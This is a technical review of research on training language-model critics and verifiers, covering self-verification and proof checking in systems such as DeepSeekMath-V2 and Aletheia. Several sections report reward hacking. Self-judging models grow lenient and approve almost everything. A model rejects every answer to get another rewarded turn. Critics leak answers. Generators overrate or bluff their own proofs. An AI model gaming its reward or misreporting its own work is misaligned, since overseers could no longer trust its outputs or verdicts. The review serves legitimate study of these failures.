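*Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (Yu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) describes RCO, a method that rewards critiques using another model's preferences instead of an answer key. This allows it to cover tasks such as summarization, where a program can't check whether the answer is good. The generator writes five refinements for each critique, and Qwen2.5-72B compares each one with the original response. A refinement scores 1 if the judge prefers it, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if the judge prefers the original. The judge makes each comparison twice, with the order reversed, because models can favor a response for its position. The critique's reward is the average of the ten scores.

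Yu and colleagues tested RCO on dialogue, summaries, question answering, math and code. GPT-4 compared the revised answers with the originals. With Llama-3-8B as the critic, revisions scored 84.3 out of 100 when the critic was trained with RCO, 75.8 when it was untrained, and 72.9 when it was trained on a judge's preferences between critiques. On MATH, accuracy after revision was 32.31% with RCO, 25.36% with the untrained critic and 21.91% with the critic trained on critique preferences.

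Human evaluators preferred the critiques from the preference-trained model to those from the untrained model, but the resulting refinements were about equally good. A critique that appeals to readers therefore does not necessarily help a generator. RCO's reward has a similar weakness, since the judge might prefer a refinement for its style. Refinements written without any critique already scored 72.6 against the originals, so the comparison seems to favor revised text in general. The gains in math and code accuracy are stronger evidence because they are measured using known answers and tests.

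In *RLAC* (2025), the critic must make a claim that an outside validator can check. For a biography, the critic names one statement that is likely to be wrong, and the validator checks it against Wikipedia. If the statement is wrong, the critic earns a reward of 1 and the generator earns 0. If it is right, the rewards are reversed. For code, the critic proposes a test case that the program might fail.

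Writing s for the task, a for the output and c for the proposed check, the training goal is

max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)]

where R is 1 if the output passes the check. An output is fully correct only if it passes the hardest check, so a critic that always found the hardest one would make the others unnecessary. The generator never reads the critique and does not revise its output. Instead, it learns through DPO from pairs of one passing and one failing output.

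The share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B rose from 65.3% to 88.9%, with 76,800 calls to the validator. A method that checked every fact reached 86.7% and needed 438,949 calls. The improvement on code was smaller, with the average score over several benchmarks rising from 55.1 to 56.6. Reinforcement learning with a full set of tests reached 55.9.

The *RLAC* experiments also tested a frozen critic, which stopped learning while the generator continued. With this critic, the smaller Qwen3-4B reached about the same share of correct facts, but mainly by writing fewer facts. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 when both models kept learning. In the code experiments, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real bug fell from 42.3% to 33.9% over three rounds, while the share for the critic that kept learning stayed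 above 39%. Freezing the critic can thus make it less useful, because the generator learns to avoid whatever that critic catches.

### Training the generator inside the loop

Most of these methods train a critic for a fixed generator. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (Wu and Raghunathan, 2026) trains the verifier first and then trains the generator to work with it. Both models start from Qwen3-8B.

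One method trains a verifier without rewarding it for successful refinements. A model finds errors more easily when it can compare a solution with a correct one, so a copy of the model sees the correct solution and writes feedback on the generator's attempt. The verifier, which doesn't see the correct solution, learns to match the copy's output probabilities, and it also earns a reward for correct verdicts. On math problems that the generator solved less than 20% of the time, accuracy after 20 rounds was 27.4% with this verifier and 20.6% with an untrained one.

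Wu and Raghunathan measured the value of the written feedback alone by supplying the true verdict in every round. The untrained verifier's feedback added 5.2 points on these problems compared with a message that said only that the solution appeared to be incorrect. The trained verifier's feedback added another 3.2 points.

In the next step, verifier-in-the-loop training, the verifier stays frozen and the generator earns a reward if its final answer after several rounds is correct. The generator had already stopped improving under ordinary reinforcement learning, and continuing that training produced no gain. Training in the loop raised its first-attempt accuracy without the verifier from 36.7% to 47.7% on the hard problems, and from 10.7% to 14.7% on problems that the original model had failed in all 32 tries.

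The generator achieved most of this improvement without a separate verifier. In another run, it wrote its own feedback during training and never saw a correct solution. Averaged over the two sets of problems, the accuracy of its first attempts rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, compared with 31.2% when it trained with the separate verifier. The trained verifier helped more over many rounds. After 20, accuracy was 43.3% with it and 39.4% when the generator checked itself.

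### Passing on the answer

A critic can earn a reward for successful refinements by solving the problem itself and giving the generator the answer, as Critic-V's critic sometimes did. In the worked example, a critique that rejected the solution and stated the right answer might lead to eight correct refinements out of eight and earn the maximum combined reward of 2. Advice that left the generator to correct the solution itself earned 1.625. The verdict reward does not remove this incentive, because a critic that has solved the problem can also judge the solution by comparing answers.

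A critic rewarded for improving the answer acts as a second solver. Its feedback helps only on problems it can solve, and if it is a copy of the generator, it may well repeat the generator's mistakes.

Xie and colleagues instruct the CTRL critic not to provide direct solutions. Tang and colleagues, who call the problem answer leakage, tell their critic not to reveal any answer and use rules to remove leaking critiques from the supervised fine-tuning data. But neither method penalizes leaks during reinforcement learning, when the incentive to leak is strongest, and neither study reports how often the trained critic gives away the answer.

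The published CTRL critiques show that advice can be hard to distinguish from a solution. In one problem, the program must decide whether any circle of numbers fits a given list of which neighbors are equal. The critique contains no code, but it describes a different algorithm in five steps. Programs revised with CTRL were also less similar to the originals than programs revised after self-criticism (0.313 versus 0.482 on average). This may mean that the critic often supplied a new approach, which can be good advice but can also amount to most of a solution.

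The results with GPT-4o are some evidence against simple copying. GPT-4o with the CTRL critic solved 25.45% of the CodeContests problems, more than either GPT-4o or the critic's base model solved alone. With Critic-V, by contrast, the weaker generators usually scored below the critic's base model. Copying could still explain the CTRL result if the critic solved problems that GPT-4o could not. A better test would have the trained critic attempt every problem, then measure whether its feedback helps the generator on those the critic fails.

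RLAC avoids the problem because the generator never reads the critique, and the critic is rewarded only for faults that the validator confirms. Wu and Raghunathan's verifier has no such incentive either, because its reward does not depend on refinements.

### What these critics are separated from

All six methods start the critic with a fresh context, but in Critique-RL the critic also sees the earlier drafts and critiques from the second round on. None of the methods is designed to hide the generator's reasoning, and in Critique-RL the response explicitly includes it. The methods differ more in their weights and in the evidence used for training.

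| Method | Critic's weights | Outside evidence |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL, Xie and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy of the generator; also tested with GPT-4o | Program tests, in training only |
| RefCritic, Tang and colleagues | Fine-tuned copy of the generator; also tested with larger models | Answer key, in training only |
| Critique-RL, Xi and colleagues | Same base model as the generator, trained separately; also tested with other models | Answer key, in training only |
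| RCO, Yu and colleagues | Several pairings of critics and generators | None; another model judges refinements in training |
| *RLAC* | Same starting model as the generator, trained separately | Fact checks or program runs, in training only |
| Verifier in the loop, Wu and Raghunathan | Fine-tuned copy of the generator, or the generator itself | Correct solutions, in training only |

When these critics judge a new answer, they have no separate evidence.

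The CTRL results allow a rough check of whether separate weights help. Xie and colleagues had Qwen2.5-Coder and GPT-4o criticize programs without training either as a critic. After one round, the average score over the three benchmarks was 41.9% when each model criticized its own programs and 42.1% when each criticized the other's. With the trained CTRL critic, the same two generators averaged 43.0%. Switching to the other model's weights thus added about 0.2 points, while training the critic added about one.

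## DeepSeekMath-V2: a proof verifier that is checked in turn and then merged with the generator

CTRL, RefCritic and Critique-RL trained their critics on tasks with an answer key or a set of tests, which mathematical proofs usually lack. Many problems ask for a proof of a given statement, so there is no final answer to compare. Even when a problem has a numerical answer, a solution can reach it through faulty logic or a lucky error. Programs such as Lean can check proofs in a formal language, but mathematicians and models mostly write proofs in ordinary language, so a reader has to judge whether each step follows.

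In November 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek published DeepSeekMath-V2, a model that both writes and judges mathematical proofs. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) report that models trained only on final answers often accept proofs with obvious flaws. They therefore trained a verifier first and had another model check its objections. They then used the improved verifier to train a proof generator and merged all the roles into one model. The project provides evidence both for separating the critic from the generator and for combining them.

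### Checking the verifier's objections

The training began with 17,503 contest problems from the website Art of Problem Solving. An earlier DeepSeek model wrote proofs and revised them over several rounds. Mathematicians scored a sample of the proofs. A complete and rigorous proof got 1, a generally sound proof with minor errors or missing details got 0.5, and a proof with a fatal error or a serious gap got 0. A proof that relied on a published result without proving it could not get full marks.

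The verifier reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults and gives a score. If s is the experts' score and s′ is the verifier's, the reward is

R_score = 1 − |s′ − s|

If the experts scored a proof 0, the verifier gets a reward of 1 for scoring it 0, 0.5 for scoring it 0.5, and 0 for scoring it 1. It also gets 0 if its analysis is in the wrong format.

This reward does not depend on the faults that the verifier reports. Suppose a proof divides by a quantity that could be zero, and the experts score it 0. A verifier could overlook the division, object to a valid step, give a score of 0 and earn the full reward. Similarly, many of the correct verdicts from RefCritic's critic rested on flawed analysis.

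Shao and colleagues responded with meta-verification, a check of the verifier's analysis. Mathematicians graded a set of analyses as 0, 0.5 or 1, and a further model, the meta-verifier, learned to predict these grades. It sees the problem, the proof and the analysis, and judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score. Its grade, R_meta, then became part of the verifier's reward:

R_V = R_format × R_score × R_meta

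Because the reward's terms are multiplied together, the verifier can now lose its whole reward for inventing a fault. The average quality of its analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while the accuracy of its scores stayed the same. But the meta-verifier supplied both the reward and the quality measurement, so some of the rise may come from analyses that score higher with the meta-verifier without being better.

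Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, so Shao and colleagues could automate the labeling of new proofs. The verifier writes many independent analyses of each proof. If an analysis reports a fault, several meta-verification runs check it, and the analysis counts as valid if most of them confirm the fault. A proof gets the lowest score that any analysis gave it if enough valid analyses support that score. If no analysis finds a legitimate fault, the proof gets a 1. The remaining proofs go to experts or are discarded.

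In the last two training rounds, this procedure replaced human labeling entirely. Spot checks showed that its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. Still, if every analysis misses a flaw, the proof gets a 1, and the next verifier learns to accept that kind of flaw.

### Overrating a proof in the same response

The verifier's scores served as the reward for a proof generator. The generator could repair a proof when given the faults the verifier had found. But when Shao and colleagues asked the generator to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof correct even when the verifier easily found flaws.

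The paper gives no figures for this tendency, although models that review code show a similar leniency toward work from the same turn. The verifier also differs from the generator in several ways at once. It works in a fresh context, sees the finished proof without the thinking trace, and has different weights, although the two models are closely related because each round of training starts the generator from a copy of the verifier. The generator may have lost some of its skill at judging while it learned to write proofs, or it may have kept the skill and applied it poorly to a proof it had just written. Having the generator judge its own proof in a new conversation would help separate these explanations.

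Shao and colleagues chose to train the generator to assess itself. It writes a proof Y and then an analysis Z that ends in a score s′. The verifier scores the proof, which gives s, and also grades the analysis as a meta-verifier would. The reward is

R = R_format × (0.76 × s + 0.24 × R_score × R_meta)

The table shows the reward for five correctly formatted responses, assuming R_meta is 1 whenever the generator's score matches the verifier's.

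| Verifier's score for the proof | Generator's score for the proof | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 (admits the flaw) | 0.24 |
| 0 | 1 (denies the flaw) | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 (admits minor errors) | 0.38 + 0.24 = 0.62 |
| 1 | 0 (rejects a sound proof) | 0.76 |
| 1 | 1 (recognizes a sound proof) | 0.76 + 0.24 = 1 |

Admitting a flaw does not reduce the generator's reward, since the first term depends only on the proof. Fixing the flaw raises the reward far more than admitting it does, so the best strategy is to find and fix as many flaws as possible before answering.

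The reward favors calling a proof correct even when the generator is only moderately confident, though. Suppose a proof has a 60% chance of scoring 1 and otherwise scores 0. Calling it correct earns an average of 0.24 × 0.6 = 0.144 from the second term, while calling it wrong earns 0.24 × 0.4 = 0.096. A generator that maximized this reward would call the proof correct, and 40% of such claims would be false. The verifier also determines which assessments count as honest, so the generator gains nothing by admitting a flaw that the verifier would miss.

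After this training, the generator's self-assessments helped in choosing among its proofs. Shao and colleagues ran 32 attempts at each of 31 problems proposed for the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), with up to seven revisions per attempt. The proofs that the generator rated highest were considerably better than the average proof. This result calls for caution because DeepSeek's own verifier graded the proofs, and the generator had been trained to satisfy it. The same caution applies to a test on 91 other problems, in which the model beat GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

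### Sixty-four checks per proof

For the hardest problems, DeepSeek used a much larger search and had mathematicians grade the results. The final model writes 64 proofs of a problem and 64 analyses of each proof, or 4,096 analyses in all. It then selects the 64 proofs with the highest average scores and pairs each with eight of its analyses, preferring those that report faults. It writes one revised proof from each pair, producing 512 new proofs per round. The search ends when a proof passes all 64 checks or after 16 rounds.

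This search solved five of the six problems from the 2025 IMO, enough for a gold medal. It also reached gold-medal level on the 2024 China Mathematical Olympiad, solving four of six problems and earning partial credit on another. On the 2024 Putnam competition for undergraduates, it scored 118 out of 120, while the best human score was 90. Each fully solved problem had a proof that passed all 64 checks. On the others, the model could usually identify the real faults in its proofs, but there were only four such problems across the three contests.

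One model wrote, checked and revised all these proofs, so the generator and verifier shared the same weights, though the checks ran separately from the writing. This suggests that a verifier does not need its own weights when it is used, if training has made it good at judging. The contest results do not show how much of the success came from the checks and how much from writing so many proofs.

Requiring a proof to pass every check is much stricter than taking a majority vote. Suppose a single check finds a certain subtle flaw 10% of the time. A majority of 64 checks would almost certainly approve the proof. But if the checks are independent, the chance that at least one finds the flaw is

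1 − 0.9⁶⁴ ≈ 99.9%

The same strictness magnifies the effect of false alarms. If each check has a 1% chance of rejecting a sound proof, only 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 53% of sound proofs pass all 64. At 5%, fewer than 4% pass. Meta-verification also matters for the search, because a verifier that often reports nonexistent faults would reject almost every sound proof.

*Pessimistic Verification for Open-Ended Math Questions* (Huang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) studied this rule, which rejects a proof if any of several checks finds a flaw. On 300 graded solutions to olympiad problems, extra checks steadily improved the verdicts under this rule but made almost no difference under majority voting. The best version checks the whole proof, then each half, then each quarter, and stops once it finds an error. On the full set of 1,000 solutions, a single check by GPT-5-mini accepted 91.7% of the correct proofs and about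 34% of the wrong ones. The version with up to seven checks accepted 85.0% of the correct proofs and 18.4% of the wrong ones.

The lower acceptance of correct proofs looks like a cost, but some of those proofs were not correct. Huang and colleagues examined cases in which the verifier rejected a proof that the dataset labeled as correct:

| Verifier | Serious error found | Minor error found | Baseless objection |
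|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| GPT-5 | 9 | 9 | 2 |
| GPT-5-mini | 10 | 6 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 1 | 1 | 18 |

The stronger models had mostly found real errors that the human graders missed. Qwen3-30B-A3B had mostly reported errors that did not exist, so the strict rule suits only verifiers that rarely do this.

Huang and colleagues also used Gemini 3 Pro Preview to write, check and revise proofs for the 2025 IMO. It scored 13 of 42 points without checking, 17 when every proof had to pass 12 checks of the whole text, and 22 with the checks of smaller and smaller parts. The last method used nearly eight times as many tokens as answering directly, but a quarter fewer than the 12 whole-proof checks, so its gain over those checks did not come from extra compute. These results come from only six problems.

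The formula above assumes independent checks, but the 64 checks are runs of the same model. More runs help catch errors that a single run misses by chance, but if the model consistently misreads a step, all 64 may approve it.

### The case for one model

DeepSeekMath-V2 ended up as one model, so one could see separation as a training aid that a developer can later discard. Several other projects train one model in both roles from the start.

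*PAG* (Jiang, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), short for Policy as Generative Verifier, trained a model to answer a math problem, judge the answer in the next turn of the same conversation, and revise it only if the verdict was "wrong." It used an answer key to reward both the answers and the verdicts. When Qwen2.5-7B judged its own answers to 500 competition problems, the accuracy of its verdicts rose from 47.5% to 90.7%, and the share of wrong answers it recognized rose from 14.3% to 76.4%. This is strong evidence that training can make a model a fairly good judge of its own work without a fresh context or separate weights. Revision raised average accuracy across four benchmarks only slightly, from 36.3% to 38.3%.

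PAG did need to keep the rewards for each turn separate. In one experiment, Jiang and colleagues let the reward for the revised answer also count toward the verdict before it. The model soon judged every answer wrong, because a rejection gave it another chance to earn a reward. Rewarding each turn only for its own result prevented this.

*Stepwise Think-Critique* (Xu, Lan and colleagues, 2025) puts the two roles even closer together. Its 1.5-billion-parameter model writes a short critique and a verdict after each step of its reasoning. After a first stage of training on critiques by GPT-5, the model's verdicts on its own final answers had an F1 score of 97.2, a measure that combines precision with the share of correct answers recognized, and it caught 98.3% of the wrong answers. A model that judges its answer in the same response is therefore not always lenient.

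Reinforcement learning then raised the model's average math accuracy from 39.1% to 49.6%, but the F1 score fell to 73.5, and the model caught only 65.4% of its wrong answers. It became better at catching errors in individual steps on two benchmarks, as graded by GPT-5. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult for a single model to be strong at both reasoning and critique.

Part of the decline seems to come from using the model's verdicts as rewards. In the full method, a reasoning step received a higher reward if the model's own critiques approved that step and the later ones. Without this extra reward, the model still caught 80.3% of its wrong answers, and its math accuracy was only 1.2 points lower.

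The *LongCat-Flash-Thinking-2601 Technical Report* (Meituan LongCat Team, 2026) describes a much larger model, with 560 billion parameters, that also trains in both roles. When its progress as a generator stalls, it switches to judging its own attempts, concentrating on difficult cases. The team states that this phase speeds up training and improves the model's answers, but gives no figures.

*Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners*, some of whose authors also work at Meituan, reports results for a similar method on small models. Training a 7-billion-parameter model only to generate answers gave an average math accuracy of 38.9%. Training it only to judge its own answers gave 38.4%, with about a quarter as many tokens per problem. Alternating between phases of the two tasks gave 40.3%, while mixing them in every training step gave 37.2%. Alternating also did better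 than mixing for the two smaller models. One set of weights can thus benefit from learning both tasks, but the results favor training them in separate phases.

### When the model supplies its own reward

All these methods get at least some of their rewards from an answer key, and DeepSeek's verifier was first trained on expert scores. Sharing weights is riskier when the model's own verdicts are the main reward, because an update can raise the reward either by improving the answers or by making the judge more lenient.

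*Soft-SVeRL* (Dash, Clavier and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a 7-billion-parameter model from Cohere. The model followed instructions such as length limits and required keywords, then judged its responses against a checklist. As it trained on its own verdicts, it came to approve almost everything. Its score on a benchmark with rule-based grading fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 steps.

A remedy that combined labeled examples, several votes per checklist item and a penalty for approving failed responses raised the score to 77.0% after 100 steps. Separate, stronger verifiers raised it to 84.2% and 85.0%, but after 500 steps, so the results are not directly comparable. Dash and colleagues also used the original model as a separate verifier while training a copy of it as the generator. After 200 steps, the generator scored 73.8%, almost the same as at the start. Separate weights seem to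 have prevented the collapse, but the improvement required a stronger verifier.

*Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (Chen and Pan, 2026) made a closer comparison, using models that generate images and judge whether they match a prompt. The generator was trained on scores from a judge that either shared its changing weights or used a frozen copy of the original weights. Image quality on one benchmark fell by 9.4 points with the shared judge and by 7.6 points with the frozen one. Most of the damage therefore occurred even with separate weights, because the generator learned to exploit the judge's blind spots.

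Sharing also made the judge worse at ranking a fixed set of good and bad images. Its ranking score fell from 0.812 to 0.630, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The frozen judge became less useful as the generator changed. The correlation between its scores and those of outside judges fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Chen and Pan got better results by freezing the judge after a short warm-up and sending one image in 16 to the outside judges.

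### An experiment that could decide between the two views

A similar comparison for proofs would start with one model and train it in two ways, using the same expert scores and the same amount of compute. One arm would train a single set of weights to both write and judge proofs, while the other would train two copies, one for each task. Each judge would assess proofs both in the conversation that produced them and in a fresh context without the thinking trace, as Google DeepMind's proof system Aletheia does in the second case.

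If separation is only a training aid, the merged model should judge proofs as accurately as the separate verifier, and further training should not make it more lenient. If separation still matters after the merge, the model should accept more flawed proofs as training continues. A difference that appears only when the model judges a proof in the conversation where it wrote it would suggest that the context is the cause. Shao and colleagues do not report such a comparison, or how often their final model still overrates a proof in the response that contains it.

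The judges would also need to be tested on a fixed set of proofs that experts had graded before training. As a generator improves, it stops making obvious mistakes, and the ones that remain are harder to catch. A judge can then miss a larger share of the errors without having become more lenient. This may explain some of the decline in *Stepwise Think-Critique*, where the model judged only its own answers, which changed during training.

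## Aletheia: checking a proof without the thinking that produced it

Google DeepMind's mathematics agent Aletheia checks proofs without access to the thinking trace that produced them. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop in which a generator writes a solution, a verifier examines it in ordinary language, and a reviser repairs it. All three call the same Gemini base model.

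*Accelerating Mathematical and Scientific Discovery with Gemini Deep Think* (Luong and Mirrokni, 2026) includes a flowchart with three possible outcomes after the verifier checks a solution. A correct solution becomes the final output. A solution with minor faults goes to the reviser and then back to the verifier. If the solution is critically flawed, the generator starts again. The loop ends when the verifier approves a solution or the attempts reach a preset limit.

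The verifier therefore has no separate weights. It reads the whole proof but not the thinking that produced it. Aletheia can search the web, which gives it some separate evidence about citations, but it used no tools in the olympiad test described below.

### Two explanations for overlooked flaws

Feng and colleagues separated a model's final output from its thinking tokens, added "well-chosen prompt scaffolding," and found that the model recognized flaws it had missed while writing the solution. The design is based on this observation, for which they offer two possible explanations without choosing between them.

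One is that training encourages models to bluff. Suppose a correct answer gets a reward of 1, while a wrong answer or an admission of failure gets 0. A guess with a 10% chance of being right then has an expected reward of 0.1, so guessing is never worse than giving up. A model trained this way may present a doubtful proof as finished. It has no reason to do so in a separate call where it is asked only to find faults.

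The other explanation is that a long thinking trace acts as misleading support for a wrong solution. A language model chooses each token according to its probability given all the text so far. Write x for the problem, t for the trace and y for a wrong solution. After thinking, the model writes y with probability

P(y | x, t)

and not P(y | x), its probability given the problem alone. If the trace argues for y, the first probability can be much higher than the second. The same applies to a verdict on y that the model writes with the trace still in its context.

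As an invented example, suppose a model must decide whether n² + n + 41 is prime for every whole number n from 0 upward. It isn't, since n = 40 gives 1681, which is 41². In its reasoning trace, the model works out the first ten values, finds that all are prime, and remarks several times that the pattern holds. Suppose it would answer "always prime" with a probability of 0.2 from the question alone and 0.9 after this trace. If it then checks its answer in the same context, it still sees the ten primes and the confident remarks, and may well approve. A verifier that receives only the question and the written solution sees less text that favors approval and may be more likely to try larger values of n.

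Giving a new verifier the same proof with and without the trace could help distinguish the two explanations. If the trace misleads the model, the new verifier should be more lenient when it sees the trace. If bluffing is the whole problem, it should find the flaws either way. Feng and colleagues do not report such a test.

### Scores and the option to give up

IMO-ProofBench Advanced is a set of 30 IMO-level problems. According to the March 2026 revision of the paper, Aletheia scored 93% on it, as graded by human experts. It returned solutions to 29 of the problems and scored 96% on those. A newer base model raised the overall score to 95%.

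In Luong and Mirrokni's graph, Gemini Deep Think, the reasoning system Aletheia is built on, scores about 90% with its largest amount of compute. The three-point gap equals about one problem in 30.

The difference was larger on FutureMath Basic, DeepMind's internal set of PhD-level exercises. Aletheia answered fewer than 60% of the problems, and more than 82% of its answers were correct. It scored about 46% overall, while Deep Think's best score was about 38%.

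These figures imply that Aletheia would return about 56 answers to 100 such problems, about 10 of them wrong. A system that answered all 100 and got 38 right would leave 62 wrong answers for a mathematician to find. Feng and colleagues suspect that many researchers would give up some problem-solving ability for greater accuracy, because experts have little time for checking.

The 82% is hard to interpret without the share of problems answered, since any system can raise its accuracy by attempting only easy problems. Aletheia also had the higher overall score, so skipping problems does not alone explain its advantage. How many correct solutions its verifier rejected cannot be determined from the scores.

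### What else changed

Aletheia hides the thinking trace, but it also differs from Deep Think in its prompts, division of roles and rounds of revision. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that they could not control its compute precisely. Aletheia outperformed Deep Think even when Deep Think used more compute, so extra compute is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Any of the other differences, including the hidden trace, could be responsible.

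The ablation study again compares the two complete systems, so it does not isolate the effect of hiding the thinking trace from the verifier. Deep Think solved eight of 13 problems that Aletheia had solved, using about twice as much compute. This comparison favors Aletheia because it includes only problems Aletheia had already solved, and a second run of Aletheia might also have failed on some of them. Given the prompts behind five research papers and similar compute, Deep Think reproduced Aletheia's contribution in three cases. Isolating the effect of the hidden trace would require giving the same verifier the same prompt and solution, once with the trace and once without it.

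A new call also gives the model a new thinking budget, which could itself help it find flaws. Huang and Yang (2025), in *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline*, built a similar loop from publicly available models. They noticed that Gemini 2.5 Pro nearly always used up its limit of 32,768 thinking tokens on the first draft of an olympiad solution, so their second step has the model review and improve its draft with a new budget. The drafts improved noticeably at this step, before the verifier had examined them.

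One model acts as both solver and verifier, but the verifier's prompt contains only its instructions, the problem and the solution. The verifier must check every step and classify each fault as a critical error or a gap in the justification, without repairing anything. An optional step removes mistaken objections from the verifier's report. The solver then revises the solution, which must pass the verifier five times to be accepted.

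This pipeline solved five of the six problems from the 2025 olympiad with each of three models. For the baseline, MathArena, a project that tests models on new competitions, had each model write 32 solutions per problem and choose the best one. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 31.6%, Grok-4 21.4% and GPT-5 38.1%. MathArena also ran the pipeline itself on a 2025 competition for university students, where it raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 57.7% to 94.5%.

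Like DeepSeekMath-V2, the pipeline used the same weights to write and check proofs effectively. But it combined a fresh context with extra thinking, detailed instructions, revision and repeated runs, so its success doesn't show which of these mattered most. The researchers did not measure the verifier's accuracy, and report only their impression that it seldom misses critical errors.

### The Erdős problems

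Research problems are a harder test for a verifier than olympiad problems. In December 2025, DeepMind ran Aletheia with an older base model on 700 problems by the mathematician Paul Erdős that a public database listed as open. Feng, Trinh and colleagues (2026), in *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, report that it returned 212 answers as potentially correct. Mathematicians reached a definite judgment on 200 of them:

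| Experts' judgment | Answers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 | 68.5% |
| Correct, but only for an unintended reading of the problem | 50 | 25.0% |
| Correct for the intended problem | 13 | 6.5% |

So more than two-thirds of the answers that passed the verifier were wrong. Nine of the 13 useful ones were for problems that turned out to be solved already in the literature.

The verifier could have accepted far fewer than two-thirds of all wrong answers. If Aletheia's attempts at the other 488 problems all ended in wrong answers that the verifier rejected, the verifier would have accepted 137 of 625 wrong answers, a false acceptance rate of about 22%. Its precision would still be low, because so few of the answers were correct.

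Repeating the loop until the verifier approves something makes false acceptance more likely. Suppose the verifier accepts 5% of wrong proofs and the generator submits ten wrong proofs of the same statement. If the verdicts are independent, the chance that at least one proof passes is

1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40%

Huang and Yang's rule of five passes reduces this risk.

Hiding the trace could not have prevented the 50 unintended readings, because the generator and the verifier worked from the same problem statement and Aletheia did not have the database's conventions for technical terms. Feng and colleagues observed that Aletheia tends to interpret an ambiguous question in whichever way is easiest to answer. A verifier with the same weights and information may well accept that interpretation. Giving the verifier the conventions would have been more useful than hiding the trace.

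The experts' judgments are not perfect either. For one problem, four mathematicians accepted Aletheia's original proof and a fifth rejected it. They disagreed over whether a step that appealed to "standard comparison theorems" needed more justification, and discussion did not resolve the dispute.

### FirstProof

Aletheia did much better with newer base models. On February 5, 2026, a group of mathematicians released FirstProof, ten questions from their own research, and kept the solutions private until February 13. In *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously*, Feng, Jung and colleagues (2026) ran two versions of the agent on these questions. Both returned answers to the same six and none to the other four.

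| Problem | Aletheia A | Aletheia B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Correct | Correct |
| 5 | Correct | Misinterpreted the problem |
| 7 | Critically flawed | Correct |
| 8 | Inadequate | Correct, according to five of seven experts |
| 9 | Correct | Correct |
| 10 | Correct | Correct |

The main reported result is six of ten problems solved, counting the better of two answers to each problem. The DeepMind team used its own expertise to choose the better answer. Nine of the 12 individual answers were correct. *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) explains that the organizers set no rules for this first round and did not grade the solutions. Mathematicians consulted by the DeepMind team graded them, and some were partly affiliated with Google.

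All 12 answers had also gone through a second check, in which Gemini 3 Deep Think received each problem and solution in a fresh context, with instructions to analyze the problem independently and then verify the solution line by line. This check rejected an answer to Problem 3 that Aletheia B had submitted, but it stopped none of the three answers that the experts did not accept. It approved A's answer to Problem 8 and B's answer to Problem 5. It judged A's answer to Problem 7 fixable and revised it, but the revised proof was still critically flawed.

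The error in Problem 7 concerns the Euler characteristic, a number that describes the shape of a space. The proof assumes that this number must be even if the space has a symmetry that pairs up all its points, but this requires finiteness conditions that the proof does not establish. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) describes the error as highly concealed and reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also struggles to formulate a precise disproof. A verifier from another company might therefore also have missed it.

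Later evidence also points to errors that several verifiers share. *An Open Recipe for IMO Gold* (Moshkov, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that scored 30 of 42 points at the 2026 olympiad, one above the gold-medal cutoff. Two differently trained versions of Nemotron 3 Ultra each judged every proof eight times. These verifiers and an independent jury of models each estimated the total at about 32 points. The difference came entirely from Problems 3 and 6, where official graders awarded one point each. Moshkov and colleagues attribute it to a "shared blind spot" in verification by models.

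### Contextual drag

*Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides independent evidence on the misleading-trace explanation. It tests whether a wrong solution in the context pulls a model's next attempt toward similar errors. Eleven reasoning models attempted problems with no draft, then with one or two wrong drafts. They were told to check each draft, give a verdict and write a correct solution of their own. The problems came from eight sets covering math, science, code and puzzles, and were hard enough that strong open models had solved them only some of the time.

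Accuracy typically fell by 10 to 20 percentage points, though the strongest models lost less. With one wrong draft, GPT-5's accuracy fell from 91.1% to 84.8% on problems from a 2025 math tournament, while Gemini 3 Pro's stayed at 99.4%.

Cheng and colleagues then tested whether knowing that the draft is wrong helps the model. In one version, they stated this repeatedly in the prompt. They also separately analyzed the attempts where the model itself had judged the draft incorrect. The table gives percent accuracy on the same tournament problems.

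| Model | No draft | Wrong draft | Wrong draft labeled as wrong | Model judged the draft wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6 | 20.5 | 27.1 | 33.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0 | 48.5 | 40.0 | 64.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7 | 36.9 | 42.9 | 51.4 |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4 | 65.5 | 77.1 | 85.7 |

The label did not restore any of these models to its original accuracy, and GPT-OSS-120B did even worse with it. Recognizing the error helped more. Three models then scored slightly higher than they had without a draft, but GPT-OSS-20B remained far below its original score. The last column overstates the models' accuracy because it leaves out every attempt in which the model failed to recognize the error.

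A correct verdict may not be enough, because the draft stays in the context while the model writes its new solution. The model can reject one step and still keep the approach that led to it. Cheng and colleagues found signs of this in the Game of 24, where the player combines four numbers with arithmetic to make 24. They represented each answer as a tree of operations and counted the edits needed to turn one tree into another. Answers written with a wrong draft in the context were closer to that draft than answers written without it, even when the draft was labeled as wrong. The similarity persisted when the prompt no longer suggested reusing sound ideas from the draft.

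These results support the idea that a wrong argument in the context can mislead a reasoning model. They don't show that the thinking trace is the harmful part, because Cheng and colleagues removed the traces from all the drafts. The finished solutions alone caused the effect, and Aletheia's verifier also has to read a finished solution. The experiment also measured new solutions rather than the accuracy of verdicts, so it is more relevant to Aletheia's reviser than to its verifier.

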